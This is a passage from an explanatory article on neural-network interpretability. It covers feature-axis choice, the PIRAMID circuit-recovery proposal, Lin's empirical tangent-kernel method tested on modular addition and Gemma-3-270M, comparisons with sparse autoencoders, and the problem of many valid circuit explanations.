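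Rare features are easy to find this way. After rescaling, a feature that is active on 1% of inputs has a fourth-order cumulant of about 95, while an equal mixture of two such features has one of about 48. But real features are often dependent. Every plural noun is a noun, for example, so a method that requires features to be independent cannot return both "noun" and "plural noun".

Independence is also only one possible criterion for choosing axes. A sparse method describes each input with as few active directions as possible, so it would choose different axes for x_1 and x_2. With the original axes, every input needs two directions with strength 1 each, but with the diagonals it needs only one, with strength 1.41. The hand-built product network takes absolute values along the diagonals, so it uses the axes that the sparse method would choose, while a network that passes x_1 straight to its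 output uses the original ones. The activations entering the two networks can be identical, so the choice of axes has to depend on what later neurons do with these activations. The distribution of neurons can help us make this choice. In the trained product network, the leaves of the cloud of neurons lie along the diagonals, which shows which sums the layer computes.

Language models do seem to have preferred axes. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* measures how later layers respond when an experimenter disturbs the activations along pairs of directions. Disturbances of sizes u and v that have the same effect lie roughly on a curve

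|u|^r + |v|^r = constant

An exponent r of 2 gives a circle, which has no preferred axes. For directions obtained by contrasting inputs, the median exponent was about 2.4, and it fell steadily towards 2 as researchers rotated the directions away from their original orientations. Similar exponents appeared in five other models. The preference is fairly mild, because at r = 2.4 a disturbance split equally between two features has to be only about 6% longer than one along a single feature to have the same effect.

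### Connections between layers

The fourth premise is that dependence between layers reveals the circuit, but this fails if we check only one pair of features at a time. In the four-input network, the first-layer features are p = x_1x_2 and q = x_3x_4, and the second layer computes pq. For either value of p, pq is 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, so pq is independent of p. By the same reasoning it is independent of q, even though p and q together determine it.

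A search for connections therefore has to consider several lower features at once. With 1,000 features in a layer, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. The weights can narrow this search to the features that could affect a given neuron.

Researchers can also infer a connection that doesn't exist. Two features in neighbouring layers may vary together only because both depend on the same input. They can test for this by changing the lower feature while the network is running and checking whether the higher one changes. For example, flipping p while holding q fixed flips pq, which is direct evidence of a connection.

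### A test with a known circuit

In July 2026, PIRAMID suggested a tool that would search for "feature maps" and sparse "connectomes" between them. A feature map is a low-dimensional function of a layer's activations that recovers an intermediate step of the computation. It can combine many neurons and doesn't have to be a single direction that is active on few inputs. In a wide version of the four-input network, one feature map would recover p as the average activation of the neurons that detect agreement between x_1 and x_2, minus the average activation of those that detect disagreement.

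PIRAMID proposes testing the idea on networks trained to implement a known Boolean circuit or modular addition. Given only the trained network, the tool should recover the gates, the feature maps and the connections between them. For the four-input network, the correct answer would be p and q in the first layer, pq in the second, and connections from p and q to pq.

Scoring such a test will take some care. If the network learned a different pairing from the one the researchers had in mind, a tool that correctly recovered the learned pairing would seem to have failed. The researchers could avoid this by training the hidden layers to compute particular gates, or by setting the weights themselves. They also need a rule for equivalent answers, since "x_1 and x_2 agree" and "x_1 and x_2 differ" contain the same information as p.

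The circuit-recovery test is only a plan so far, and PIRAMID gives no results for it. The team's most relevant published work includes the learnability theorem, the post on superposition and the tangent-kernel experiments described below.

*Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* (2026) describes a related kind of recovery, from data instead of circuits. Variational autoencoders are networks that compress data into a few numbers and then rebuild the data from them. Some of the data came from a Hopfield model, a magnet whose couplings store several patterns. In its mean-field description, the field on each spin is a sum of a few collective variables, weighted by the stored patterns. The researchers recovered all the patterns by measuring how the rebuilt data respond to the compressed numbers. This is encouraging for reading structure from a few collective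 variables, but a Hopfield model has no sequence of gates to recover. The paper also argues that these autoencoders cannot faithfully represent data that have no mean-field description.

### The empirical neural tangent kernel

The most developed tool so far uses gradients. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, starts from the neural tangent kernel, which multiplies the output gradients for two inputs and adds up over all the weights:

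Θ_ij(x, x′) = Σ_μ (∂f_i(x)/∂W_μ) (∂f_j(x′)/∂W_μ)

Here W_μ is one of the network's weights, and i and j label its outputs. A large entry of Θ means that a small training step on x′ would also change the output on x. If only the output weights are included, Θ is the layer's ordinary kernel multiplied by the number of neurons, so it extends the kernels of mean-field theory.

In a frozen network, Θ stays the same throughout training and determines the learned function exactly. The networks that Lin studied are not frozen, so Lin computes Θ after training (the empirical tangent kernel) and hopes that its leading eigenvectors still contain most of the relevant information. Lin calls this an extrapolation far beyond the range in which the theory is valid.

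Lin looks for features by computing Θ for every pair of inputs in a dataset and finding the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector assigns a number to each input, as a feature does, so Lin can compare the two by their overlap. When several eigenvectors match several features only as a group, Lin adds up their squared overlaps, so a perfect match between two four-dimensional groups scores 4.

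The February 2026 version of the paper includes a network trained to compress 50 features into 10 hidden neurons and rebuild them. The tangent kernel's ordered eigenvalues dropped sharply after the fiftieth, so the kernel can reveal more features than there are neurons. However, each feature had its own output in this network, which makes the task easier. When features were often active together, the network could rebuild only about 10 of them. The leading eigenvectors still lined up with nearly all 50 after Lin adjusted for the features' importance in the loss, so a leading eigenvector doesn't prove that the network represents a feature successfully.

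### Waves in the tangent kernel

Lin next trained a network of 512 hidden neurons on 70% of the addition table for p = 29. After training, the leading eigenvalues formed two groups of 56. The eigenvectors in the first group matched waves in a and waves in b, and those in the second matched waves in a + b and waves in a − b. The second group appeared at about the time the network began to generalise.

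This result is weaker than it seems. The first group exists before training, because two inputs have an active input unit in common only if they share a or b. Also, every function of a with an average of zero is a combination of the 28 waves in a, so a match with all 28 shows only that the kernel picks out functions of a. The network could just as well be using a separate detector for each value. Half of the second group consists of functions of a − b, which are prominent in the kernel even though they cancel out in the network's output.

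A small transformer gives a better test because it uses only a few frequencies, which differ between training runs. In the main run, with two key frequencies, the leading eigenvectors for the final layer of weights scored 3.97 out of 4 for the waves in a + b, while random vectors scored 0.14. Lin repeated the experiment four times:

| Test accuracy | Overlap with waves in a + b | Share of the maximum |
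|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.94 of 4 | 99% |
| 96.9% | 6.41 of 8 | 80% |
| 91.9% | 4.26 of 6 | 71% |
| 67.0% | 4.36 of 8 | 55% |

Random vectors reached only 3 or 4% of the maximum. The match was better in networks that had learned the task better, which is expected if the eigenvectors track the algorithm, but four runs are too few to establish this. In another layer, the overlap with waves in a + b was less than half the maximum in two of the four runs.

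These overlaps are correlations, and Lin acknowledges that they do not show that the network depends on the directions. PIRAMID later reported an ablation, which removes part of a network to see what changes. Each eigenvector corresponds to a direction in weight space, which is the sum of the gradients for all inputs, each weighted by the eigenvector's entry for that input. Removing the directions for waves in a + b reduced accuracy "dramatically" compared with removing equally large random ones, but PIRAMID gives no figures.

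Random directions are a weak control. By construction, the leading eigenvectors of Θ correspond to the changes in weights that affect the outputs most, so removing them would probably do more damage than removing random directions, even if they had nothing to do with features. The directions for a − b would be a better control, because they also have large eigenvalues but the answer does not depend on them.

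### Grammar in a small language model

Lin also applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google with 18 layers. The dataset was 1,024 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each passage was 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Lin chose the passages so that eight parts of speech were equally common as the next word. An automatic tool labelled the words' grammatical properties.

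For every layer, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors of the tangent kernel, using only the neurons' output weights. The baseline was the top 25 principal components of the activations, which are the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. For each grammatical property, Lin picked the best direction on half of the passages and scored it on the other half. The score is the probability that a passage with the property ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

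| Property of the next word | Tangent kernel | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitive | 0.9995 | 0.983 |
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner, such as "the" or "my" | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Average of all 14 properties | 0.888 | 0.854 |

The tangent kernel did better on 13 of the 14 properties. The test half contains only about 64 examples of each part of speech, so a score of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.03, roughly the size of the average difference. But the tangent kernel also did better on most properties in three repeats with new passages, so the overall advantage is probably real.

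It is less clear where this advantage comes from. The tangent kernel uses the activations of neurons inside a layer, weighted by how strongly the model's output responds to them, while the principal components came from the layer's total output, without weighting. Principal components of the same inner activations would have been a more informative baseline. The properties also describe the word that the model is about to predict, which favours a method that uses output gradients. It is not yet known whether the tangent kernel can find features that the model uses only in intermediate steps.

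### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the small networks, mentioned at the start, that rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions. They start from a different idea of what a feature is:

| | Sparse autoencoder | Tangent kernel | Proposed feature maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature is | a direction that is active on few inputs | a pattern over inputs to which the outputs respond strongly | a low-dimensional function of many neurons |
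| Requires | a large sample of activations | gradients on a small sample of inputs | a theory or estimate of how the neurons are distributed |
| The researcher chooses | the dictionary size and the degree of sparsity | the inputs, the weights and the number of eigenvectors | the form of the distribution |
| Tested on language models | many, including very large ones | Gemma-3-270M | none |

Far more evidence supports sparse autoencoders. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), they can find features that are easier to interpret than individual neurons, but the decomposition is not unique. For example, Greenspan and colleagues describe how a feature for "scientist" can split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as the dictionary grows. They argue that the resolution of an interpretation should match the finest scale at which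 the network has learned structure, and a dictionary size chosen in advance may not do this. Lin also cites Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

The tangent kernel gives the same eigenvectors every time for a given network and dataset, but they are not necessarily the right features. When several eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors is equally valid, which is the axis problem again. Eigenvectors must also be at right angles to one another, a restriction that sparse autoencoders don't have, so two features that are often active on the same inputs cannot both be eigenvectors.

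Nobody seems to have compared the tangent kernel directly with sparse autoencoders yet. Lin did not train a sparse autoencoder as a baseline because about 65,000 tokens are probably too few. One could instead train it on much more text and score it on the same passages. PIRAMID plans to make this comparison on larger models and datasets.

### Many circuits for one network

A more basic objection is that there may be no single circuit to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to detect when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every subnetwork, and they found 85 that gave perfect answers on their own. They could interpret the neurons in each of these as logic gates in an average of about 536 consistent ways.

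They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that behaved like each step, including when they intervened on the network. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways, and more than one explanation remained after choosing the sparsest. The median number of explanations, counting interpretations of subnetworks, rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. The number fell when a network had to learn up to four gates at once, perhaps because the gates had to share neurons.

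At a workshop in April 2026, Noa Rubin, who co-authored the mean-field theory of modular addition, presented mean-field theory as a way to select the most likely circuits. Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) mentions this only briefly in its summary of the workshop, so the details have to be filled in.

It is partly convincing, because many of the competing circuits may differ only in which of several similar neurons they include. Suppose a network computes the product x_1x_2 of two ±1 inputs with three copies of |x_1 + x_2| and three copies of −|x_1 − x_2|, and only the sign of the output counts. Every subnetwork with at least one neuron of each kind gives the right answer, so there are 7 × 7 = 49 perfect circuits. With five copies of each, there are 961. A statistical description treats all of them as one circuit with two kinds of neuron.

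Selecting the most likely circuit is harder. The posterior gives the probability that training produces particular weights, so it can show that one kind of network is more likely than another. It can't distinguish between two interpretations of the same network, such as two of the 536 ways of assigning gates in a subnetwork, because both refer to the same weights and so have the same probability. A statistical description can rule out some of these interpretations only with an added rule, for example that a good interpretation must also apply to other networks trained on the same task.

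Researchers would then need to know when two networks have the same interpretation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a formal criterion and proves that similarity between representations can help determine whether two networks meet it. The choice of similarity measure matters, because two layers can have the same kernel even when their neurons have quite different codes.

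Méloux and colleagues also consider that a unique explanation may be unnecessary. An engineer who wants to predict or change a network's behaviour may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so reliably. But two circuits that agree on every tested input may lead to different predictions about what happens when someone edits a neuron or the inputs change, so it would still be important to know which predictions they share.
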